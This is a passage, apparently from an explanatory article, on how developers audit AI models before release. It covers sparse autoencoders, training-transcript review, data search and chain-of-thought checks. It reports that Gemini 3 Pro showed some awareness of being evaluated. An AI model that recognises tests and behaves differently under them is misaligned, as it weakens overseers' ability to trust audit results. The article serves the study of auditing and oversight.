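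Peng, Movva and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders in *Position*, arguing that they may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This would explain why the autoencoders did badly at detecting harmful intent, a concept the researchers already knew, yet gave useful clues in some audits. But discoveries also need to be compared with baselines, because older Claude models could often guess such explanations from a description of the behaviour alone.

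### What developers combine before release

Audits of commercial models already draw on several families of methods. Before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind read the model's training transcripts, a black-box method that few outsiders could use because they don't have the transcripts. The team found that the model showed some awareness of being evaluated and made odd remarks such as "My trust in reality is fading".

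In its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic needed three kinds of evidence to explain the model's answers in Russian. The outputs revealed the problem, natural-language autoencoders suggested a cause, and a search of the training data confirmed that cause.

For GPT-6 Astra, also in 2026, OpenAI drew heavily on behavioural tests and the chain of thought, but concluded that developers need other techniques too. Inner methods are an obvious candidate, and they could help without being complete. Wiblin sums up Nanda's hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. That would still miss about a fifth, so Nanda wants other techniques to fill the gaps.
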